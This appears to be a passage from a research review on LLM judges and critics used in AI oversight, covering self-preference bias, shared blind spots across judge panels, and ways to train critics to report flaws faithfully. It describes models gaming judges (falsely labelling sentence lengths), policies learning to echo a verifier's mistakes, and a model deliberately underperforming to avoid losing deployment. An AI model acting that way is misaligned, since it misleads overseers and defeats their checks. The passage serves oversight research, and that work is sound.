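Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer above a competitor's, but the panel as a whole also ranked Claude's answers first 69 percent of the time. Both Qwen models usually ranked their own answers below competitors', though not as far below as the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than outside judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, perhaps because it scores all answers strictly but its own less so.

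The measured gap of 1.22 places slightly overstates how far a judge moves its own answer up, because each outside judge also moves its own answer up, which pushes the other seven down. If all eight judges do this equally, each moves its own answer up by seven-eighths of the gap, or about 1.07 places.

A more serious limitation is that physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment measures disagreement between judges. A judge that ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do could be right.

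### How both findings can hold

Roytburg and colleagues have the same judge assess wrong answers from different authors, while Ansari and colleagues have different judges assess the same answer. A model that judges its own answers by the same standards it used to write them would show little bias in the first test and a lot in the second.

Suppose a model has learned, wrongly, that older patients need a higher dose of some drug. It recommends the higher dose in its own answer and, as a judge, gives that answer a 90 percent chance of being the better one. It also gives 90 percent to another model's answer that makes the same mistake, so Roytburg and colleagues' test finds no self-preference. Judges without this error give the first model's answer only 20 percent, so a comparison between judges shows a gap of 70 percentage points. Different standards for how much to hedge or which risks to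 mention first could produce a similar gap.

This explanation works best when the other model's answer contains the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results when they used only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, although with fewer examples. The average excess also nearly disappeared on competition mathematics, where wrong answers can differ in many ways and many judges were probably just unsure.

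A study of story ideas is harder to reconcile with shared standards. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models' tastes differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Yet judges did not favour their own selections on average, once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied. Individual judges varied a lot in both directions, so this average may hide real differences. The models had also chosen elements for their usefulness but judged them on qualities such as originality and coherence.

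Self-preference isn't universal either. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside models had scored as about equal. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an arbitrarily picked answer when both came from other models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19 and 42 percent, so it was biased against its own answers. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. These results depend heavily on the outside models' scores, because any error in matching the answers would look like bias in the judge.

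### Hiding the author and using rubrics

Hiding the name of each answer's author did not prevent self-preference in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the average effect fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The self-preference evidently came from the answers themselves.

Labels can still add bias. Chae and colleagues showed judges the same selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". The judges scored them 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale under the first label, whether or not it was true. This may differ from the medical result because a model doesn't necessarily connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself. Khullar and colleagues had found little effect from telling a model that it wrote something, but their judges were rating code and actions, where taste matters less than it does for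 stories. It makes sense to leave such labels out, though this won't remove the rest of the bias.

Only some forms of rubric reduce self-preference. In the medical study, five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, evidently did not reduce it, since it stayed almost unchanged at 1.26 places when they were removed. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on each of five dimensions and then take a majority vote. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5 percent among strongly biased models.

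Pombal and colleagues tested yes-or-no rubrics whose correct answers a program could check. Models using these rubrics favoured their own answers less than when choosing between two answers, but about as much as when giving a single overall score. In medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100. Rubric items about communication and emergency referrals were especially prone to self-preference.

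Some of the largest effects appeared in programming, where each rubric item was whether a program would pass a particular test. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs on 128 of the 337 tests they failed, or 38 percent, about 20 times its average of 1.9 percent for programs from other families. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass failing code from its relative gpt-oss-120b as failing code from unrelated models. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's own code from about 20 to about 4, so a mixed panel greatly reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

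### Flaws that a judge excuses or doesn't see

A critic that favours its own answers may detect a flaw in one but leave it out or discount it, or it may not recognise the flaw as a flaw. In the first case, a better prompt might get the critic to report the flaw or give it more weight. In the second, honest reporting won't help because the critic hasn't detected a flaw to report.

For factual errors, most of the evidence points to a blind spot. Llama 4 Scout gave other models' wrong answers nearly as much credit as its own, so leniency towards itself could explain at most the 6.5-point difference. Roytburg and colleagues also found that judges were about as uncertain when the wrong answer was their own as when it was another model's.

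GPT-5's programming results point the same way. Whether a program passes a test is a factual question, which leaves little room for leniency. GPT-5's own bugs could simply be subtler than other models' bugs, so Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that both GPT-5's program and a similarly capable model's program had failed. GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times as likely to pass its own program, depending on the other model. Perhaps the misunderstanding that caused the bug also misled GPT-5 when it checked the code. (Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, however, and one bug may be easier to spot.)

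Reasoning for longer doesn't seem to help a judge catch its own mistakes. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on simple instruction-following checks rose from 84 to 92 percent. But it then overlooked its own failures about 1.6 times as often as other models' failures, when before it had overlooked both about equally often. The 1.6 figure has a wide margin of error because it is based on only 64 of Claude's own failures. If it holds up, the extra reasoning mainly helped Claude catch other models' mistakes.

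Evidence that judges excuse flaws is weaker. The best comes from a study by Chae and colleagues, in which changing the label on identical content changed its score. A judge may have seen the same weaknesses under both labels but given them less weight under its own. However, the study included no known flaws and did not test what the judges had detected.

Yang and colleagues use the term "Machiavellian" for judges that can tell good answers from bad but favour their own. In one test, these judges identified the better answer in pairs that differed greatly in quality. In another, they favoured their own answers in pairs of nearly equal quality. Neither test shows a judge detecting a flaw in its own answer and then excusing it.

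A decisive experiment would start with mistakes that the judge had really made, not planted ones. Researchers would correct each mistake with the smallest possible edit and then run three comparisons:

1. The judge chooses between its flawed answer and the corrected version. Both are almost entirely its own text, so self-preference should mostly cancel out.
2. It makes the same choice for another model's answer containing the same mistake. This shows whether it can detect the mistake in unfamiliar text.
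3. It compares each flawed answer with a third answer that is better than both flawed answers but worse than either corrected version.

A judge that can't pick the corrected version of its own answer over the flawed original probably doesn't detect the flaw. If it can, but still ranks its flawed answer above a third answer and another model's flawed answer below that third answer, it probably detects the flaw but penalises it less in its own answer. Researchers could also have the judge critique each flawed answer separately to see whether it reports the mistake. Testing the judge on a few harmless edits would show whether it was responding to the correction or merely to editing.

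### When the policy wrote both answers

In the reinforcement stage of the 2022 constitutional pipeline, one model wrote both answers in each pair, so any bonus a critic gave for authorship would go to both and cancel out. The bonus also cancels out when a critic scores answers separately, as long as training compares each score only with those of the policy's other answers to the same prompt. We therefore can't use the 1.22 places in the medical study to estimate the size of the error in this kind of training.

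A critic's preference for familiar text doesn't cancel out between two answers, because one will usually be more predictable to the critic than the other. Wataoka and colleagues found this preference even when the judge had written neither answer. Suppose a better but unusual answer should get a soft label of 0.57. If the preference for familiar text shifts the log-odds by 0.4 towards the other answer, the label falls to about 0.47, and the preference model learns to score the worse answer higher. Over many comparisons, the policy could drift towards the most predictable way of answering.

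Shared standards can also distort these comparisons. If the policy usually recommends the wrong dose but gets it right in one of the two answers, a critic with the same false belief will prefer the wrong answer, and training will make the mistake more common. A test for self-preference wouldn't detect this, because the policy wrote both answers.

The 2022 critic was typically a plain pretrained model, so it was related to the policy but not identical to it. Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that a model's text is also familiar to related models, although the models they tested had already been trained to follow instructions.

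A critic's preference for its own answers matters when a developer mixes answers from several models. If half the pairs compare the policy's answer with one from a stronger outside model, a critic copied from the policy could favour the policy's answer even when it is worse. The policy would then learn less from the stronger model.

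## Flaws that policy and critic both miss

If the policy and the critic have both learned the same wrong drug dose for older patients, the critic will approve an answer that gives that dose. Training the critic to be more candid won't help, because it hasn't detected an error to report.

From outside, this blind spot can look the same as a failure to report a detected flaw, because the critique doesn't mention the flaw in either case. If an overseer later discovers the mistake and the critic gives the correct dose in a new conversation, that doesn't show that the critic detected the mistake when it wrote the critique. A model can answer a question correctly and still fail to apply the same fact when it reads somebody else's answer.

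### How often models make the same mistake

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

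Models agreed on more of their errors when they had the same developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for those factors. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and have it marked wrong. Some questions also have one especially tempting wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Open-ended answers can go wrong in more ways, so we expect models to give exactly the same wrong answer less often.

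Kim and colleagues studied how shared errors affect judging by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the policy answers 70 correctly. Both are right on 65 and both are wrong on 15, and on 9 of those 15 they give the same wrong answer. The judge then marks 65 + 9 = 74 of the policy's answers correct. It passes 9 of the policy's 30 wrong answers because it gave the same ones, and rejects 5 right answers because its own are wrong. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models, with judges overrating models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrating more accurate ones.

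The judges in that experiment never read the other models' reasoning. A real critic might notice a bad step in an argument even when it agrees with the conclusion, so the experiment shows what happens when a critic relies only on its own beliefs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without a key. They measured how similar two models are by how much more often the models agree than their accuracy alone would predict:

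similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B to be right 67 percent of the time, although Llama was clearly better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

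Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable. If that trend has continued, critics may share more blind spots with policies just as people rely more on critics. But the evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old.

### Nine judges, about two votes

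Asking several critics is an obvious remedy, but it works much less well when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, and a judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation:

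effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges would count as nine votes if they were uncorrelated and as one if they were perfectly correlated. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because together they can never count as more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, votes.

Each judge was wrong about a third of the time. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on about one pair in 25,000, but they were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Kohli's figures imply that they also gave the same wrong label on 29 of those 51. An overseer who looked only at the votes would have trusted those 29 unanimous verdicts most.

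Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a judge counted as wrong sometimes just held a minority view. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. On a separate task with fixed answers, choosing the better of two responses, it was worth 2.0 votes, and the best single judge scored 95.5 percent to the panel's 92.7. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456, perhaps because they reasoned in similar ways.

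### Why the average correlation is not enough

The number of effective votes describes how much the panel's average varies. It doesn't determine how often every judge fails at once, as Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves. An invented example with three critics, each of which misses 50 of 100 flaws, shows why:

- In panel A, all three critics miss the same 25 flaws. Each also misses 25 that the other two catch.
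- In panel B, no flaw escapes all three. Each pair of critics misses 25 flaws that the third catches, and all three catch the remaining 25.

In both panels, any two critics share 25 misses, the number expected by chance, so the correlation is zero and the formula gives three votes for each panel. Yet all three critics in panel A miss the same 25 flaws, while in panel B at least one critic catches each flaw. The best way to combine the reports also differs. A majority vote catches 75 flaws in panel A but only 25 in panel B. Acting on any single objection would catch all 100 in panel B, but it would also raise more false alarms.

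Models seem to fail together more often than the average correlation between their errors suggests. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. That is about 2.5 times the rate the correlations predict, although 17 is a small number. These models were solving problems, and a critic that can't solve a problem may still recognise a bad solution.

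A majority vote can also discard correct answers that only some members of a panel give. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4 percent of the time, but their majority vote was right only 84.3 percent of the time, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

A falling correlation can even be a bad sign. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias had supported the same answer, so that these judges were now wrong on the same pairs. Reversing a fifth of all labels lowered the correlation from 0.22 to 0.07 and raised the effective number of votes from 3.4 to 6.0, which made the panel look more independent although its majority verdicts had become less reliable.

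Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an error common to every critic can't be identified from the critics' scores or their disagreements. If three critics give an answer 8, 8 and 9 out of 10, the answer may deserve about 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three may be overrating it by about 3 points. Averaging the scores removes errors peculiar to one critic but leaves the shared ones.

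Finding a shared error therefore requires a check from outside the panel, such as a program that runs the code or a person who looks up the dose. A stronger model is a less reliable check because its own mistakes can distort the comparison and it may miss the same errors as the panel.

### Whether a critic from another provider helps

The best evidence in favour comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems. They measured a critic's usefulness as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a policy gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a critic accepts 54 of those and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 74 accepted answers, or 73 percent, are right, a gain of 13 points. If the critic accepted only 8 of the wrong answers, the gain would be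 27 points.

Critics from other model families produced the largest gains, and models checking their own answers produced the smallest. Critics accepted more wrong answers when the policy's solutions resembled their own. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer usually takes the same knowledge as giving it. An outside critic may therefore help least with the factual errors it shares with the policy, which are the hardest to notice.

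*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in six small models that answer questions about medical images. When the models weren't shown which model had written each answer, every one was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each critic was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a critic that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70 to 90 percent of its own.

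Comparisons between judges are less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The average was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so the three judges were worth only 1.4 independent votes. In Kohli's study, judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others (0.44 versus 0.39), and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

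A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied two classifier-like judges that return probabilities instead of text. When one of them, Jev, was confidently wrong, ordinary language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. Part of this overlap may come from a shared convention about what deserves a high rating, since nearly all the judges were harsher than the human raters.

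These findings are compatible because Lu and Jin compare an outside critic with a model checking its own work, while Hossain and Kohli compare pairs of different models from the same provider with pairs from different providers. Replacing a copy of the policy with any other capable model probably removes some blind spots, but it may matter little whether that model comes from the same provider. The advantage of an outside critic isn't universal, either. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics, GPT-5 was worse at catching Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors than at catching its own.

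Weaker models make more distinctive errors. In Hossain's study, the correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But low correlation alone doesn't show that a judge detects anything, because random verdicts would also be uncorrelated with every other judge's. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5 percent of general comparisons, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different providers. On safety comparisons, the mixed panel was right 71.3 percent of the time and the three leading models 68.0 percent. Each set had only 300 to 400 pairs, so neither difference means much.

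A copy of the policy can still be a useful critic if it has something the policy lacked when writing the answer. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several such advantages, including a narrower task, a targeted search for evidence, and rival answers that reveal a disagreement.

### When the critic lacks the source

A critic misses some flaws because it can't see the material that would reveal them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieves three passages and replies that they don't settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Anyone who compared the first reviews with the passages might think the judge had ignored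 an obvious contradiction.

A more capable judge doesn't make up for a missing source document. Kumar and colleagues scored judges on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises when a judge finds real errors and falls when it makes false complaints. The best judge without the source scored 0.217, while a mid-tier judge with it scored 0.336. On a separate set of 1,100 claims, three judges of very different prices averaged 57 to 59 percent accuracy across true and false claims without the source, and 78 to 80 percent with it.

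Judges without the source also invented flaws. They marked 73 to 80 percent of the text in error-free answers as wrong, compared with 25 to 57 percent when they had the source. Acting on such reports can make answers worse. In one experiment, a model revised its responses using comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and the share of instructions it satisfied fell from 84 to 70 percent. When the model was told to revise without any comments, the share was 87 percent.

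However, giving judges more material doesn't always help. Access to the source raised their average accuracy in checking summaries of long documents only from 68.9 to 70.0 percent, presumably because they failed to use the relevant part. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the article undid most of the article's benefit, because the judge flagged true statements missing from the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that every judge relying on the same reference inherits the same gaps.

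In constitutional training, a critic that sees only the conversation and two answers can't look up the Brown and Wilson citation. It would need a search tool or a database to confirm a suspicion about the citation. It can still help a little by admitting that it could not check the source.

### Telling a blind spot from an omission

Suppose a developer has a set of answers with confirmed flaws that the critic approved without comment, and a corrected version of each. Five tests can help show why the critic was silent. Each should start in a fresh conversation, so that one test doesn't give away the answer to the next.

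**Ask directly.** The developer asks whether the specific claim is right, for both the flawed answer and its corrected twin. If the critic objects only to the flawed one, it can detect the flaw, and the original silence may have been an omission. But the question may also have prompted a check that the critic never made before. Suppose it now objects to 30 of 100 flawed answers and to 10 of the 100 corrected ones. If it raises false alarms at the same rate on flaws it can't detect, then

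d + 0.1 × (100 − d) = 30, so d ≈ 22

In about 22 of the 100 cases where the critic didn't mention a flaw, it may have detected the flaw and left it out. In the other 78, it seems to have missed the flaw or lacked the information needed to detect it, unless it also withholds what it detected when asked directly.

Having the critic answer the original question itself also helps. If it makes the same mistake, it probably shares the policy's belief. Jin and colleagues' models made the same mistake in 79 percent of cases, even when they couldn't see the earlier answer. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the critic noticed the flaw and left it out, because it may not have worked out the answer when it wrote the review. Answering first has mixed effects as a remedy. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that it made judges much better at catching errors when they knew the right answer, but worse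 at judging when their own answer was wrong.

Next, the developer adds a short passage that settles the question, such as the relevant line of a dosing guideline. If the critic now reports the flaw, it probably lacked the information or held a false belief that the passage corrected. It could also have had a doubt that it was unwilling to report without support. If it still doesn't report the flaw, it may have failed to use the passage, given it too little weight, or withheld the objection. Asking the critic what the passage recommends would at least show whether it understood the evidence.

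The developer can **vary the wording** by repeating the original review with different phrasings, answer orders and stated audiences. A flaw that the critic misses under every wording is more likely to be a blind spot, although an untried wording might still reveal it. If the critic reports the flaw only under some wordings, the wording may affect whether it detects the flaw, or only whether it reports it. Changing only the stated audience helps to distinguish these possibilities, as long as the critic puts the same effort into each review.

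With access to the critic's weights, researchers can test whether a probe on its activations distinguishes flawed from corrected answers during the original review, before any follow-up question. They should train the probe on other examples of the same kind of flaw. Success would show that the activations contained information about the flaw even though the critic did not report it, which is the most direct evidence of an omission. It would not show that the critic used the information, and failure would make a blind spot more likely without proving one.

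**Developers can compare the first critic with an unrelated one.** The second critic should get the same material, and developers should choose it for making different errors on known cases, since a different brand name is a poor guide. If it finds the flaw, the material was sufficient, and the first critic either had a blind spot or left the flaw out. Developers need the other four tests to tell which. If both critics miss the flaw, they may share a false belief, lack the same evidence, or have both detected the flaw and left it out, for instance because similar training taught them to ignore that kind of flaw.

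All five tests need flaws that somebody has already confirmed, so a mistake that the policy, the critics and the developers all accept as true would never enter the test set.

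## Training critics to report more faithfully

Developers usually train a critic that writes reasons by checking only whether its verdict matches the human choice. *EnGRICH* points out that a critic choosing between two answers is right half the time even if it guesses, whereas a model rarely reaches the right answer to a hard mathematics problem by chance. When the critic guesses correctly, training reinforces whatever critique it wrote.

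### Matching a critic's reasons to people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how well critics' reasons match those of human experts. The researchers, many of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, started with pairs of answers that experts had compared, along with the experts' explanations of their judgments. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped the vague ones. Each critic then listed five reasons and gave a verdict, and another model matched the critic's reasons to the expert's points. Each reason could match only one point, so a broad remark couldn't count as several matches. The score is the share of the expert's points that the critic matched, averaged over all pairs. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4.

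In one example, a user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The expert preferred answer B, noting that A left out the product's name, used hashtags that don't suit ads, and broke the character limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 made three of the expert's four points, missing only the one about hashtags. o3-mini made none of them, and instead praised B's emoji and clear labels and gave B credit for describing its own ads as "Under 100 Characters". A policy could earn that credit by putting the same words above an ad of any length.

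Over the whole test, o3-mini's score was almost 50 percent lower than o3's, although the two chose correctly about equally often. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but their measure can't show intent, because a low score could mean either that o3-mini didn't notice the missing name or that it noticed and listed weaker reasons instead. The measure also gives no credit for a sound reason that the expert didn't think of, so it is hard to say how bad 0.4 is without knowing how often two experts would make the same points.

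### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

Wang and colleagues then trained critics with a reward that multiplies the two parts:

reward = verdict (1 if right, 0 if wrong) × quality of the reasons

To score the reasons, they go down the critic's list and, at each reason that matches a human point, record the share of reasons so far that have matched. They then add up these shares and divide by the number of human points. With four human points and matches in first, second and fourth place, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4 = 0.69. If the three matches come third, fourth and fifth, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. The critic therefore scores best by listing the important flaws first. False complaints after the last match don't lower the score, so a critic has no reason to withhold its suspicions and little reason to avoid inventing flaws.

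The table compares this reward with one for the verdict alone. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points matched, general test | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Human points matched, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

Training on verdicts alone made the critic's reasons worse. Both critics earned about the same reward for their verdicts during training, but the one rewarded only for verdicts shifted from specific evidence to vague or one-sided remarks. Wang and colleagues explain that checking evidence takes a lot of effort and barely changes the reward, so the critic learns to rely on easier cues.

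Rewarding critics for their reasons as well as their verdicts also made the verdicts more accurate. Compared with rewarding verdicts alone, it raised a 30-billion-parameter critic's accuracy from 84.9 to 87.1 percent on the RM-Bench benchmark and from 75.7 to 82.0 percent on JudgeBench. A policy trained with this critic scored 69.1 percent on creative writing, compared with 62.0 percent for one trained with the verdict-only critic. Rewarding reasons alone failed because the critic's verdicts began to contradict its reasons.

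Small choices in the scoring formula affect what a critic learns to leave out. *EnGRICH* trains a second model to list the key points that a good critique should cover, and to label each one as matched, missing or misstated. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers with each label, then

score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a critic has covered three of four key points and has only a suspicion about the fourth. It scores 0.86 if it leaves the suspicion out, 1 if it states the point correctly, and 0.75 if it gets the point wrong. Mentioning the suspicion raises its expected score only if it has at least a 43 percent chance of being right, so this reward teaches the critic to omit weaker suspicions. The formula also ignores complaints that have nothing to do with a key point. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes a stricter measure, which penalizes the critic for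 every complaint that matches nothing in the human critique.

### Doing without human explanations

Few datasets include human explanations, so in *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write most of their reference explanations, usually by giving it the right verdict and asking for the reasons. The critic gets a reward only if its verdict is right and a second judge decides that its critique captures the main reasoning of the reference explanation. In their example of a right verdict with the wrong reason, a user's presentation has gone badly, and the critic prefers the sympathetic answer because it has bullet points.

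Before training, 40.0 percent of a 14-billion-parameter critic's correct verdicts came with reasons that failed this test. Training that rewarded only its verdicts raised the figure to 46.9 percent, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2 percent.

Lai and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that bad reasons harm the policy. They trained the same policy with two critics whose verdicts were about equally accurate (74.1 and 74.7 percent). The reasons failed the test in 40.0 percent of the first critic's correct verdicts and 59.0 percent of the second's. The policy kept improving with the first critic, but with the second its performance collapsed while its reward kept rising. Across the handful of critics they compared, the policy's final performance correlated at 0.95 with how often the critic was right for the right reasons, but only at 0.37 with how often it was right.

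Several good reasons can support the same comparison, so a critic may give a sound one and still fail this test. Lai and colleagues reply that the strongest models rarely fail, which suggests that good judges converge on the same reasons. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, judged the matches and had the lowest failure rate, at 5.6 percent. Other leading models may agree with Gemini partly because they have learned similar habits.

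Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, score critiques without reference explanations. They rate whether a critique's claims are sound, whether it covers the issues that matter, and whether its claims support the verdict. Another model lists the issues that matter without seeing the critique. Overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in another. A critique that scores 0.9 for soundness, 0.3 for coverage and 0.8 for support gets 0.6 overall.

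Sun and colleagues sample eight critiques for each pair of answers. When all eight reach the right verdict, a reward based only on verdicts is the same for each, so it provides no training signal. The researchers can still train the critic to prefer the best-justified critique to the worst. Their critic's score for matching the points humans made rose from 0.21 to 0.26, although its training included no human explanations.

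### Checking the checker

The Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar problem with mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic, called a verifier, to list the faults in a proof and score it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They rewarded the verifier according to how close its score was to an expert's. It therefore got the full reward for giving a fatally flawed proof 0, even if the faults it listed didn't exist.

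To prevent this, they trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the reported faults are real and justify the score, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by its rating. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. (The meta-verifier supplied these ratings, so they may flatter a verifier trained to satisfy it.)

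This method targets invented faults. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept a report that finds no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. The verifier still loses reward for scoring a bad proof too high, but it doesn't have to list every fault. Suppose a proof has two fatal gaps. A verifier that describes one correctly and scores the proof 0 gets the full reward. If it reports both but misdescribes the second, it gets half, so it is safer to leave out the fault that is harder to describe.

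Shao and colleagues reduce omissions by running the verifier many times, generating up to 64 reports per proof. If each report had an independent 10 percent chance of naming a fault, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 proofs. But reports from one model aren't independent, and a fault that the verifier always leaves out would stay hidden.

They also trained the policy to assess its own proofs. Before this, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. The new reward is

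reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-assessment)

A wrong proof gets a reward of 0.24 if the policy's self-assessment reports the fault and 0 if it calls the proof correct. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. After training, the policy typically identified the real faults in proofs it couldn't complete.

However, "accuracy" here means agreement with the verifier's score. Suppose the policy knows that its proof has a fatal gap, and the verifier catches the gap with probability *q* but otherwise gives the proof full marks. If the self-assessment passes the quality check either way, the expected rewards are

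admitting the gap: 0.24q + 0.76(1 − q)

claiming success: 1 − q

Admitting the gap increases the critic's expected reward only if *q* is above one half, and changing the two weights doesn't move this threshold. For faults that the verifier usually misses, the critic's best strategy is to predict the verifier's mistake and agree with it. This strategy is the human simulator from the SmartVault example, with a verifier in place of the human.

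### Confessing after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" on request after answering. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, reports whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep any reward it gained by cheating and get more for admitting it.

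In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled sentences of other lengths "(12)" and "(18)", which could fool a judge like o3-mini in the advertisement example. It then confessed that it had not met the word counts.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that it failed to confess must be higher. If it had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22 percent of those. OpenAI says that almost all the misses came from genuine confusion, such as the model not realising that it had made a mistake. A reward for honesty can't fix such blind spots.

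In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions before and after training. The trained model was more likely to admit breaking an instruction, where before it often said it was unsure. The main exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, in which the model found out that a high score would prevent its deployment. It often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the questions on the form honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

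A critic could fill in a similar form after each verdict, listing flaws it noticed but left out and anything else that affected the score. OpenAI's experiments cover a model's reports on its own answers, so they don't show how well this would work for reviews of another model's answers.

### Honest reports or convincing ones

A more basic objection is that most of these methods reward a critic for agreeing with human reasons or satisfying a second judge, rather than for reporting what it detected. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a reward model that sees only text can't tell the reasoning that led to a verdict from a justification made up afterwards. A critic could choose the longer answer whenever that works and still learn to write the reasons an expert would give.

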